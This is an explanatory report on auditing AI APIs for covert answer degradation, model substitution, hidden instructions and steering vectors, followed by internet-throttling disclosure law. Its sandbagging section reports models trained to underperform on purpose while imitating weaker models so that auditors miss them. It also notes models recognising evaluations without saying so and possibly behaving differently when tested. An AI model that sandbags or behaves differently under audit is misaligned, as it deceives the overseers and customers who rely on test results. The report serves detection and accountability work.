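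When an audit compares many groups, chance alone can produce a convincing pattern. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30.7 million programs that seven models wrote while assigned a gender, one of 112 countries or one of 234 occupations. Country seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 comparisons, but each country had relatively few programs, so its average was noisy. The researchers shuffled the results within each task 1,000 times to see how much variation chance would produce, and the typical variation between countries was no larger. Occupation had a small, repeatable effect on the form of the code, but no occupation was consistently worse off across models. An auditor who reported only the lowest-scoring country would have claimed a bias that probably wasn't there.

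### Unknown triggers, accounts and recognition

CrowdStrike could guess which subjects to try, because the political sensitivities of a Chinese model are well known. Anthropic named the subject of its June safeguard. If a provider discloses nothing, the auditor has to search across many topics, and each one adds another chance of a false positive. On a service that degrades no topics, 100 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about five topics, and the chance of flagging at least one is over 99%.

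One remedy is to demand stronger evidence for each topic. If the auditor divides the 5% risk among the 100 topics, the first example above needs about 1,060 prompts per group instead of 450. Screening all the topics and then retesting the suspicious ones with entirely new prompts needs fewer prompts. Kübler and colleagues also offer a test for when only one of many tasks has got worse. It compares the largest drop, adjusted for the number of disagreements, with simulations of how large the largest drop would usually be if nothing had changed. Pooling all the topics into one test works better if the decline is general, but it can miss a decline in one topic when the other ninety-nine are normal.

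A provider might also treat some accounts differently. Anthropic expected its June safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but an outsider couldn't tell whether this was only because few organisations do that kind of work. The audit can also change how a service treats an account, since OpenAI applies extra checks after a run of risky-looking requests. Spreading prompts over several accounts helps, but new accounts may be treated differently from one a company has used for years. Volunteers with established accounts could run the prompts, much as volunteers ran Wehe, if they switched off the assistant's memory of earlier conversations.

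A provider could detect an audit from well-known test questions or an unusual burst of similar requests, and avoid degrading the answers. The model may also detect the audit on its own. Anthropic's Fable 5 system card describes Mythos 5's rates of awareness that it is being evaluated as "significant, and not always verbalized". If this awareness changes answers on neutral and suspect tasks equally, it cancels out of Δ. If it makes the model more careful only on suspect tasks, the audit will understate the problem. Using new, realistic, unpublished tasks makes detection less likely, but an outsider can't rule it out.

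A negative result is therefore much weaker evidence than a positive one. If 300 independently chosen prompts produce no weakened answer, and the auditor is certain to recognise one, they can be 95% confident that the true rate for prompts of that kind is below about 1%. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) develops guarantees of this type for models that check other models' work, including bounds that stay valid if the auditor looks at the results as they arrive and stops early. The guarantee weakens as users' prompts differ more from the audit's. If the two distributions of prompts overlap by at least 95% (a total variation distance of at most 0.05), the limit rises from 1% to 6%, and there is no useful limit for a trigger that the auditor never thought of.

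### Evidence from research on sandbagging

Researchers have tried to detect sandbagging using far more access to the models than a customer has. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, performing below their ability on certain tests. The other three did not, but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

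In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. Reading the answers failed partly because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so the sandbaggers' mistakes looked like those a less capable model would really make.

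A provider could weaken answers on a topic without making them look strange. Comparing topics helps because the service's strong results on closely matched neutral tasks give some idea of what it can do. An auditor still has to show that the suspect tasks aren't simply harder for the service.

Another method is to look for scores below chance. On questions with ten options, a model that guesses at random gets about 10% right, and a score far below that suggests the model knows the right answers and avoids them. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), researchers told small models to underperform on such questions. The models tended to favour particular positions in the list rather than avoid the right answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, that habit gives a score near 10%, so the model appears not to know the answers.

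Training was the most successful method in the contest. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly in that phase, partly because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. The method also requires the ability to train the model, and it wouldn't remove a hidden instruction or steering vector that a provider adds each time the model answers.

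## Testing which model is answering

A quality test can miss even a complete change of model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of unofficial resellers in which one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The two models score 44.6% and 42.9% on a test of graduate-level science questions. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, an auditor would need about 13,700 questions for each model. The gap was 11 points on competition mathematics, but an auditor who didn't test mathematics would probably have seen nothing wrong.

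Two models are often easier to tell apart by their typical wording than by their scores, because substituting one for the other usually changes the wording even on subjects where it barely changes the score. To test for substitution, an auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then compares the wording of the answers. The auditor does not have to grade the answers or work out which topics are harder. But the auditor needs a trusted copy, so the best-developed methods work only for open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights.

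### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) requires only text from the service and the copy. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both, then takes pairs of answers and counts the positions where the two have the same token or character. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answers should match the copy's about as often as the copy's match one another.

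The distance between the two on one prompt is:

D = E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2E[k(P, Q)]

P and P′ are two answers from the copy, Q and Q′ are two from the service, and k counts the positions where two answers match. Suppose each answer is a single word. The copy gives "blue" 80% of the time and "grey" 20%, while the service gives each word half the time. Two answers from the copy match 68% of the time, and two from the service match 50% of the time. An answer from the copy matches one from the service 50% of the time. D is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.18. It would be zero if the service gave each word as often as the copy does.

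The auditor averages D over all the prompts and uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the result.

Gao and colleagues tried this on 25 Wikipedia passages, with each of the two models being compared continuing every passage ten times. At a 5% false positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against lower-precision models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

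In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each audit. Eleven services differed from Meta's published weights at both precisions the researchers considered acceptable. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a coding test, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between services. *Model Equality Testing* also compares wording, which suits chatbots better than agents that act through other software. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to the tools an agent chooses.

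### Ranking each answer

A dishonest provider could notice a prompt sent ten times and route repeated prompts to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the service only once, but it needs the trusted copy's probabilities for each token as well as its text.

The copy first generates 100 answers to the prompt. The auditor then scores all 101 answers by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each word came, averaging the logarithms of those positions. An answer full of unexpected words gets a high score. The service's answer then gets a rank:

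r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a different model wrote the answers, the ranks tend to bunch together, often near 1. Zhu and colleagues measure the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

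ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. The terms in the sum are small when the ranks are evenly spread. One audit takes 100 requests to the service and 10,000 answers from the copy.

The researchers simulated providers that answered anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests with an altered model. Averaged over that range, the test detected 4-bit versions of three small models 39% to 64% of the time, but it mostly missed 8-bit versions. It detected hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safety training 86% to 90% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter on only 500 examples. Anthropic listed hidden instructions and adapters among its methods for the original Fable 5 safeguard, so this kind of test can detect them in principle. A gentler instruction would probably be harder to detect than one telling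 the model to ignore its rules.

On live services, the test flagged two hosts of a Llama model in 96% and 99% of trials, and usually passed one host each of a Mistral and a Gemma model. By contrast, *Model Equality Testing* flagged the same Mistral host every time, because the service left out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, *Model Equality Testing* flagged the host in 21% of trials.

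### Separating odd settings from odd answers

A mismatch can have many harmless causes, such as a missing space. Hosts also choose their own temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and some discourage repetition or add a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to tolerate these choices and still catch a provider that substitutes another model on a small share of requests. A setting tends to shift every answer slightly, whereas occasional substitution leaves most answers unchanged but makes a few very odd.

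The auditor needs the full weights of the advertised model, in order to calculate the probability of every possible token at every point in the service's answer. A token's surprisal, s, is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely words have a high surprisal. At temperature T, the score for an answer is:

z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Hₜ is the model's expected surprisal at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. Suppose an answer's total surprisal is 40 units above expectation and the standard deviation for such an answer is 12. Then z is about 3.3, which is rare for text the model wrote itself.

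The audit has three steps:

1. Find the temperature that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero.
2. At that temperature, count the answers that still score above 3.
3. Flag the service if the count exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, the auditor finds the number of odd-looking answers that honest audits exceed only 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these numbers. For 200 requests, the thresholds were between 5 and 8. If a provider substitutes another model's answers for 10% of the 200, perhaps half of those 20 need to look odd for the audit to detect the substitution.

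The researchers collected 143,955 responses from six substitute models and 26 honest services, which hosted Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The test's highest false positive rate on any honest service was 6.9%. With 200 requests and a 10% substitution rate, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and type of request. An audit cost under $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

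The test's main failure was in detecting a substitute that closely resembled the real model. When the previous release of the same Qwen model gave long answers through its developer's own platform, the test caught it no more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

Making a test tolerate more settings can reduce its ability to detect substitution. When the researchers adjusted *Model Equality Testing* and the rank-based test to accept the same range of settings, neither detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. *API-TAIL* tolerates only the settings that the auditor includes. When those settings did not include repetition penalties, it flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits. When they did, it still flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Flagging that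 host is a false positive if the auditor is looking for substitution, but a correct detection if the auditor is looking for altered prompts.

### Resellers and gateways

Outsiders can't run the weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, but they can check a reseller by comparing its answers with those of the official service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. It keeps the questions that the official service answers consistently, even if wrongly. A cheaper model may not know the fact and is unlikely to make the same mistake.

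The official service's answer to the same question sometimes changes, so the researchers first calculate an upper limit, p₀, on how often this happens. If k of the reseller's n answers differ from the official ones, the researchers use a binomial distribution with probability p₀ to calculate the chance of at least k differences, and flag the reseller if that chance is below 5%. In tests on 16 commercial models, this caught all 155 substitutions that a reseller might have a reason to make and produced no false positives. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, not counting the work of collecting the questions.

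They then tested 28 services on six reselling platforms and flagged seven, six of which claimed to be Claude models. On one platform, 47.9% of the answers sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the official ones, compared with 4.3% when the official service was checked against itself. A low price was a useful warning sign. On seven platforms that sold Opus at two prices, the test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on only one.

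Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a larger problem among what they call shadow APIs, resellers that offer closed models where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They identified 17, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 services from three of the resellers with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its replies to a fixed set of questions, and 11 failed. Two of the three services sold as GPT-5 gave replies that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. On services whose real model they knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine ones and missed 5% of the substitutions, so these errors can't explain the 11 failures.

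Gateways forward requests to several companies' models, and test results suggest that some gateways substitute a different model for only part of the traffic. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent 275 requests per model to ten anonymous gateways and used trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each reply. The table gives the results for the official services and four of the gateways.

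| Service | Replies identified as GPT-4o | Replies identified as GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 98% | 97% |
| Gateway A | 93% | 97% |
| Gateway B | 86% | 35% |
| Gateway C | 62% | 48% |
| Gateway D | 47% | 13% |

A score of 48% doesn't mean that Gateway C replaced 52% of the answers, because adding an instruction or shortening a reply could also cause classifier errors. But the researchers found no disclosure of any of these practices in the gateways' public documents they reviewed.

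Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, try to estimate the share directly. They ask for random numbers, which language models are bad at producing, so each model has its own favourite digits and patterns. Some replies are so untypical of the advertised model that they count as signs of another one. If a gateway substitutes a share ε of the answers, and a share q of the substitute's answers show such a sign, the number of requests needed to see at least one is:

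m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

δ is the acceptable risk of seeing no signs of substitution. With ε at 10%, q at 50% and δ at 5%, about 60 requests are enough, but only if the genuine model almost never produces the same signs. In tests with 17 commercial models, the method detected 30% substitution about 85% of the time with 80 requests, and estimated the substituted share to within about four percentage points. Those figures exclude 54 of the 272 possible pairs of models because they were too hard to tell apart.

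### What a passing result can hide

Comparing a reseller with the official service can't detect changes made by the official provider. If Anthropic weakens Claude's answers about training infrastructure, an honest reseller passes on the same weakened answers, and the two match. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service with its own earlier output, which would work for a closed model if someone had saved enough answers. But Anthropic released Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard already in place, so there was no earlier, unrestricted output to save. None of these tests would detect a limit added during training, because the limited model is the one advertised.

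A service can also pass an identity test and still give bad answers. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited. Yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. On a legal test, its accuracy was 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. *Model Equality Testing* found no difference in this model at any of the three resellers on mathematics questions. The researchers could not establish the cause, which may have been a hidden instruction, a cap on the length of the reasoning or a formatting fault.

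Sometimes software changes a request before it reaches the right model. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* examined software that translates requests from one company's format into another's. Of 685 translations, 18.5% changed information about instructions, roles or tools without warning, even though the software could have preserved it. In one experiment, a Gemini model refused to use a disabled tool 11 times out of 11 when told not to use it, but never refused after a program deleted that instruction. A test that sends only simple questions would not run the part of the software that fails.

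Substitution on a single topic is easy to miss because these tests average over prompts. *Model Equality Testing* still detects it better than random substitution at the same overall rate, but only if the auditor's prompts include the topic. Suppose a tenth of the prompts concern the topic, and the host substitutes another model on all of them. If the distance on those prompts is D, the average distance is 0.1D. If the host instead replaces a random tenth of the answers to every prompt, the average is only 0.01D, because the distance grows with the square of the share replaced.

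Honest services can also fail these tests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies hosting the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in precision and in the software that performs the calculations. Fang and colleagues tested honest services under ordinary business settings, such as a customer-support role or added reference documents. *Model Equality Testing* flagged them in 29 of 30 trials and the random-number test in six, while Fang and colleagues' own method flagged none. The answers were compared with ones collected under other settings, so *Model Equality Testing* correctly detected a change in output but couldn't show whether the model had changed.

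### Testing one topic at a time

An auditor who suspects degradation on a particular subject can run any of the text comparisons on prompts about that subject, using neutral prompts to the same service as a control. If the host has lowered the model's precision for everyone, the answers should differ from the trusted copy's on both sets of prompts.

The two sets may still differ for innocent reasons. In Gao and colleagues' audit, one company's Llama model passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on both programming tasks and general instructions, perhaps because those prompts are more sensitive to lower precision. The auditor therefore also needs honest hosts of the same model, preferably including some with reduced precision. With D for the distance from the trusted copy, A for the audited service and H for an honest host, the estimate is:

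Δ = [D(A, suspect) − D(A, neutral)] − [D(H, suspect) − D(H, neutral)]

This has the same form as the comparison of quality across topics, but it measures whether the answers changed, not whether they got worse. A positive Δ would justify grading the answers, which is slower.

As with quality tests, concentrating on one subject greatly reduces the number of requests needed. With q at 50% and a 5% risk of seeing no sign, Zhang, Zhang and Qin's formula requires about 20,000 random requests if a provider intervenes in 0.03% of all traffic, and the genuine model could produce a false sign no more than once in 400,000 answers. If every request on the suspect subject triggers the intervention, six requests are enough, and the genuine model could produce a false sign as often as once in 120 answers. A mild intervention would leave fewer signs and take more requests. The random-number prompts can't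 be used for this because they have no subject.

DeepSeek would be a good candidate for such an audit, since CrowdStrike tested only the downloadable weights. An auditor could send programming tasks with and without politically sensitive details to DeepSeek's API and to a copy of the model on their own computers. If the API's answers differed from the local copy's only when the sensitive details were included, the cause would probably be something on DeepSeek's servers. The auditor would have to confirm that both were the same release. The comparison would not detect the flaws that CrowdStrike reported, because the weights produce them in both places.

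A provider could still recognise the audit. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary-looking prompts partly to prevent this, but they have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

### Verification from inside the service

A cooperating provider could give better evidence than the model's output, including for closed models. The simplest kind is a signed record of each answer. It could contain hashes (short codes that change if the content changes) of the user's message, the full text that the model read, the weights, and any adapter or steering vector, along with the random seed. The signature proves that the provider issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true. A provider that secretly adds an instruction or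 a vector can leave it out of the record, although a false record would be useful evidence if an employee later exposed it.

An independent inspector with access to the weights could check the records by repeating the calculation. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts checks that use a shared random seed with *Model Equality Testing* and the rank-based test, which only establish that answers are statistically consistent with a model. With the seed, the inspector can work out which token the model should have picked at each step, apart from occasional differences due to rounding. A steering vector that changed the wording would produce a series of wrong tokens. An added instruction would too, as long as the inspector starts from the user's own message and an approved system prompt, not from the text the provider says the model read.

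Secure hardware can replace some of that trust in the provider. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a hash of the program loaded there and signs it with a key built into the chip. Users can compare the hash with a published value. Zhang, Zhang and Qin note that earlier researchers saw rare model substitution as a reason to rely on trusted hardware, because so few answers contain evidence of it.

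Attestation would reveal an altered prompt only if the protected program assembles the whole prompt. If other software rewrites the engineer's question before it reaches that program, the hardware will still attest that the approved model answered, even though the question was altered. Encrypting her message so that only the protected program can read it would prevent this. A steering vector would change the measurement if it were part of the program or the weights, but not if the program loaded it later from an unmeasured file. The approved program could also contain a steering routine from the start, so somebody has to inspect the code behind the published hash, and inspect it again after each update.

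A cryptographic proof can show which model answered without a trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a code that ties it to those weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that output from a particular input. The proof would fail if the provider added a steering vector, unless the calculation it had agreed to prove already included one. If the proof covers the user's exact message, it would also fail if the provider altered the prompt. The provider could commit to its system prompt too, which would keep the prompt secret but let users check at least that it was the same on every subject.

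The main obstacle has been the time it takes to generate a proof. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove that a small image-recognition model had made a single prediction. A language model makes a separate prediction for each token, so at that rate a 500-token answer would take about two weeks. Researchers have since designed proof systems specifically for language models, so the 2022 figure is a poor guide to how long a proof takes today.

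A provider could commit to a record of each answer when sending it, and an inspector could later choose 1% of the answers at random for a proof or a repeat calculation, so the provider wouldn't have to prove every answer. If the provider had weakened 300 of a million answers (0.03%), the inspector's 10,000 checks would very probably include at least one weakened answer. Unlike an outside auditor, the inspector could recognise that answer as weakened and wouldn't need to guess which topic to test.

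## Disclosure rules for internet throttling and how they worked

An inspector can check an AI provider's internal records only if the provider cooperates, and a provider that secretly weakens its answers has little reason to. Governments can require cooperation by law, as they have tried to do with internet providers for almost twenty years. Some rules ban internet providers from slowing particular kinds of traffic, while disclosure rules allow the slowing but require providers to tell the public about it. In the United States, the disclosure requirement has stayed in force while federal bans have been adopted and later removed. The European Union has had both kinds of rule since 2016.

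### The Comcast decision

When the Associated Press confirmed in October 2007 that Comcast was interfering with BitTorrent, no federal rule clearly prohibited this or required Comcast to admit it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, had only a statement of principles from 2005. In August 2008 it voted three to two that Comcast had violated those principles. It did not fine Comcast, but ordered it to describe its practices in detail, stop the interference by the end of the year and tell the public what would replace it. Comcast switched to a system that slowed the heaviest users on congested parts of its network, whatever programs they were using, and published a description of it.

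In April 2010 a federal appeals court overturned the decision because the FCC had not shown that Congress had given it authority over Comcast's network management. The court didn't decide whether the interference was acceptable. Comcast had already replaced the old system and did not bring it back.

Comcast's is the clearest case in which independent measurements led an internet provider to change its practices. Publicity did not stop the blocking at once. The FCC (2011), citing Dischinger and colleagues, later said that providers had apparently kept covertly blocking thousands of BitTorrent uploads in early 2008, months after the first reports. In March 2008, while the FCC was already investigating, Comcast promised to change its system, so the threat of an order may have mattered more than the order itself.

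### The American transparency rule

The FCC adopted its first formal rules in December 2010. The transparency rule required every broadband provider to publish accurate information about its network management, performance and commercial terms. The information had to be good enough for customers to make informed choices and for other companies to build products that worked on the network.

The FCC expected the disclosures to have readers besides customers. Start-ups could learn about technical limits before launching a service, and the wider internet community could spot harmful practices and suggest fixes. The FCC could also use the information to enforce its other rules. It observed that providers might prefer to disclose little, because better-informed customers find it easier to switch.

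The order came with a sample of what to disclose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Releases Details on Net Neutrality Rules* (2010), a law firm's summary, picks out several of the items, including how often the network was typically congested and whether the provider inspected traffic. The main items that bear on throttling were:

| Subject | What the FCC expected providers to publish |
|---|---|
| Congestion management | Which traffic they managed and why, what triggered the measures, how often congestion occurred, and how customers would be affected |
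| Treatment of particular applications | Whether they blocked, slowed or favoured any applications, and why |
| Performance | Expected and actual speeds and delays, and whether the service suited uses such as video calls |

If this rule had applied in 2007, Comcast could not have lawfully kept quiet about BitTorrent.

The FCC did not require providers to publicly disclose details that would undermine security or reasonable network management. For example, a provider did not have to describe its spam filter so precisely that a spammer could defeat it. The FCC said it might later require providers to give it such details in confidence. Providers could therefore keep a filter's inner workings secret without misleading customers about how they treated traffic.

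Later orders changed the ban on throttling far more than the duty to disclose it.

| FCC order | Throttling | Disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fixed-line providers could not unreasonably discriminate between kinds of traffic | Transparency rule introduced | In 2014 an appeals court struck down the discrimination rule but kept the transparency rule |
| 2015 | Banned on fixed and mobile networks | Expanded | An appeals court upheld the order in 2016, and the FCC later repealed the ban |
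| 2018 | Ban removed | Kept, without most of the 2015 additions | Transparency rule still in force |
| 2024 | Ban restored | Kept | An appeals court suspended the order in August 2024 and set it aside in January 2025 |

The FCC's *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015) banned blocking, throttling and paid prioritisation, in which a provider favours some traffic in return for payment. It also added requirements to the transparency rule, such as reporting packet loss and warning customers directly if their own usage was about to trigger a significant slowdown. This warning was the closest American equivalent to a per-answer notice, because it told an individual customer about a specific restriction.

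The FCC reversed course in an order released in January 2018. County of Santa Clara's *Petition for Review* (2018), a legal challenge to that order, reproduces its reasoning. The FCC concluded that "transparency is sufficient to protect the openness of the internet" and that rules on providers' conduct cost more than they were worth. It dropped the direct warning but still required providers to disclose whether they throttled traffic and, if so, which kinds.

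In April 2024 the FCC voted to restore the ban. The order depended on classifying broadband as a "telecommunications service", which the FCC can regulate much more heavily than an "information service". On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that broadband is an information service, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. The decision left the 2018 order in force, including the transparency rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025). The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) then removed the 2024 rules, which had never taken effect, from the official code.

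The FCC has no ban on throttling in force as of December 2026, although California passed its own in 2018. Internet providers must still publicly disclose accurate information about how they manage traffic, either on a public website or by sending it to the FCC.

### Broadband labels

Few people read a provider's network management policy before they buy broadband. In 2021 Congress told the FCC to require a short label for broadband plans, modelled on food nutrition labels. Large providers had to comply by April 2024 and smaller ones by that October.

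A label gives the price, fees, data allowance, contract length, typical upload and download speeds, and typical latency (the delay before data arrives). For network management, it gives only a link, so a customer can compare two plans' speeds from the labels but has to open another page to find out whether either provider slows video.

In July 2026 the FCC voted to simplify the labels. Its *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (2026) lets a provider's website show a link or an icon instead of the label, which puts the page on network management two clicks away. Someone who buys by phone will hear a summary of prices, speeds and contract terms, which doesn't have to mention network management.

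The FCC also decided to drop two requirements that mainly helped investigators. Providers had to publish their labels in a machine-readable file and keep old labels for at least two years after they stopped selling a plan. The FCC found no evidence that anyone had used the files to build tools for consumers, and noted that it could demand historical records if needed. A researcher who measures a slowdown does not have that power and may need the old label to find out what the provider had promised at the time.

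Sources differ on when these changes apply. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC's Streamlined Broadband Label Rules Take Effect September 14* gives a single date, but under the FCC's order only a change to the definitions takes effect 30 days after official publication. The label changes must wait until the White House Office of Management and Budget completes its review and the FCC announces a date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Eases Broadband Label Rules* (2026) also describes most of the changes as awaiting approval, and suggests that the FCC might not pursue providers that adopt them early. The label still lists prices, typical speeds, latency and data allowances under the new rules.

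### Whether customers read the disclosures

The FCC conceded that replacing labels with links may mean fewer people read them, but it had no good measure of how many had read them before. FCC Chairman Carr (2026) argued in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that cluttered labels stop being a quick and easy shopping tool. The internet provider Breezeline told the FCC that labels displayed next to promotional text overwhelmed many customers. It cited a December 2024 Wall Street Journal headline, according to which no one knew how to read the labels. Breezeline had an interest in simpler rules, and a headline is weak evidence about what customers understand.

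Public Knowledge (2026) and other advocacy groups objected that the FCC was relying on providers' complaints instead of evidence from consumers. The FCC cited a 2007 study of mortgage forms even on whether customers understand a label better when they read it or hear it. The agency has now told an advisory committee to examine whether people know about the labels and use them. The committee's first report is due within two years of the order's publication.

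Disclosure can be useful even if few people read it, because one engineer or journalist who reads a policy closely can compare it with measurements and alert everyone else. Topolski, who traced Comcast's interference from his home, could have used a published policy this way. But the FCC's changes to the labels make this work harder by removing the files and archives that a specialist would use.

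### AT&T's "unlimited" plans

The best-known American penalty for undisclosed throttling came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers. According to the FTC, AT&T began slowing customers on "unlimited" mobile plans in 2011 after they had used as little as 2 gigabytes in a month, which could make web browsing and video nearly impossible. AT&T had slowed more than 3.5 million customers by October 2014, when the FTC filed its complaint.

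According to 9to5Mac, AT&T replied that the slowdowns affected only a small number of customers and that it had texted them when throttling began. If so, these customers received something like a per-answer notice. But the FTC's complaint was that AT&T had advertised the plan as unlimited, and a text sent months after customers signed up came too late to help them choose a plan.

AT&T also argued that the FTC had no authority over it, and an appeals court rejected this only in 2018. On 5 November 2019, the company agreed to pay $60 million (Axios, *AT&T to pay $60 million to settle unlimited data case*, 2019), or about $17 for each of 3.5 million customers. AT&T issued credits and refunds in 2020, and the FTC later sent out nearly $6.3 million in partial refunds. The FCC had proposed a $100 million fine over the same plans in 2015, under the transparency rule, but only the FTC's case led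 to payments to customers.

The settlement required AT&T to prominently disclose any significant limit on speed or data whenever it advertised either, but it did not forbid throttling. The company could not put the limit in fine print or behind a link. This standard is stricter than the one for broadband labels, where a link to the network management policy is enough.

It is hard to tell how much the case changed AT&T's conduct. The company said in a statement quoted in Next TV's *AT&T Pays $60M to Settle FTC Unlimited 'Throttling' Investigation* that it had been years since it had throttled customers in the way the FTC described. The lawsuit may have contributed to that change, but so may a faster network or competition from other carriers.

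### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015) generally requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally. They may use reasonable traffic management if it is transparent, proportionate and non-discriminatory. They may treat categories of traffic differently only when the categories have different technical needs. A video call, for instance, tolerates less delay than a software download. Providers may not base these measures on commercial considerations or use them to monitor the specific content of the traffic.

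Beyond this, a provider may not block, slow or degrade particular content or applications, except for as long as necessary to:

- comply with the law, including court orders;
- protect the security of the network, its services or users' devices;
- prevent or relieve exceptional or temporary congestion, while treating equivalent traffic equally.

The exception for congestion is narrow. If a network is regularly overloaded for long periods, the EU expects the provider to add capacity. Li and colleagues found that most of the video limits they tested applied equally at busy and quiet times, so a provider would struggle to justify such limits as a response to congestion.

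European providers must also explain in each contract how traffic management could affect the customer's service. For fixed lines, the contract must state the minimum, normally available, maximum and advertised speeds, and explain what the customer can do if the service keeps falling short. If a monitoring tool certified by the national regulator establishes a significant and lasting shortfall, the law treats the provider as having failed to deliver what it promised, and the customer can use the remedies available under national law.

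Suppose a contract promises at least 100 Mbps 90% of the time, and a customer takes 30 measurements on different days. If the provider is keeping its promise, about three should fall below 100 Mbps. The chance of eight or more falling below is under 1%, assuming the measurements are independent. The customer doesn't have to prove why the line is slow or that the provider intended it.

Speed promises are less clear in practice. Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, reports in *L'état de l'internet en France* (2026) that it has set up a working group, at the operators' request, to agree on a more consistent way to apply the disclosure rules. One term still unsettled is the "normally available" speed of a fixed line, which the EU has required providers to state for ten years.

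National regulators enforce the regulation. They can demand information about how a provider manages traffic and require it to justify its measures. Each country must set penalties that are effective and dissuasive. BEREC, the body of European telecom regulators, published guidelines on 30 August 2016 to keep national regulators' decisions consistent. ComReg's *Implementation of EU Open Internet Access Regulations in Ireland* (2024) describes these as recommendations that regulators should take into "utmost account". BEREC revised them in 2020, and again in 2022 after rulings by the EU's highest court.

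### Arcep and Wehe

A general speed test can't show that a provider is slowing one video service, because it doesn't send that service's traffic. In November 2018 Arcep began offering the public a French version of Wehe, the app that replays recorded traffic in both its original form and a disguised form. By December 2020 people in France had run about 145,000 tests, and Arcep reported that none had detected differentiation. A new version added French video services and a test for whether a provider treated some ports differently. Users who see a discrepancy can report it to Arcep, which then investigates.

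Use of the app has since fallen. Advanced Television's *Big tech players 53% of France internet traffic* (2024) reports just over 13,000 tests in 2023 and 680,000 since the launch. In 2025 Arcep counted just over 8,000, or about 22 a day for the whole country. These tests are divided among several operators and many applications, so there may be too few to reveal throttling that affects only some customers.

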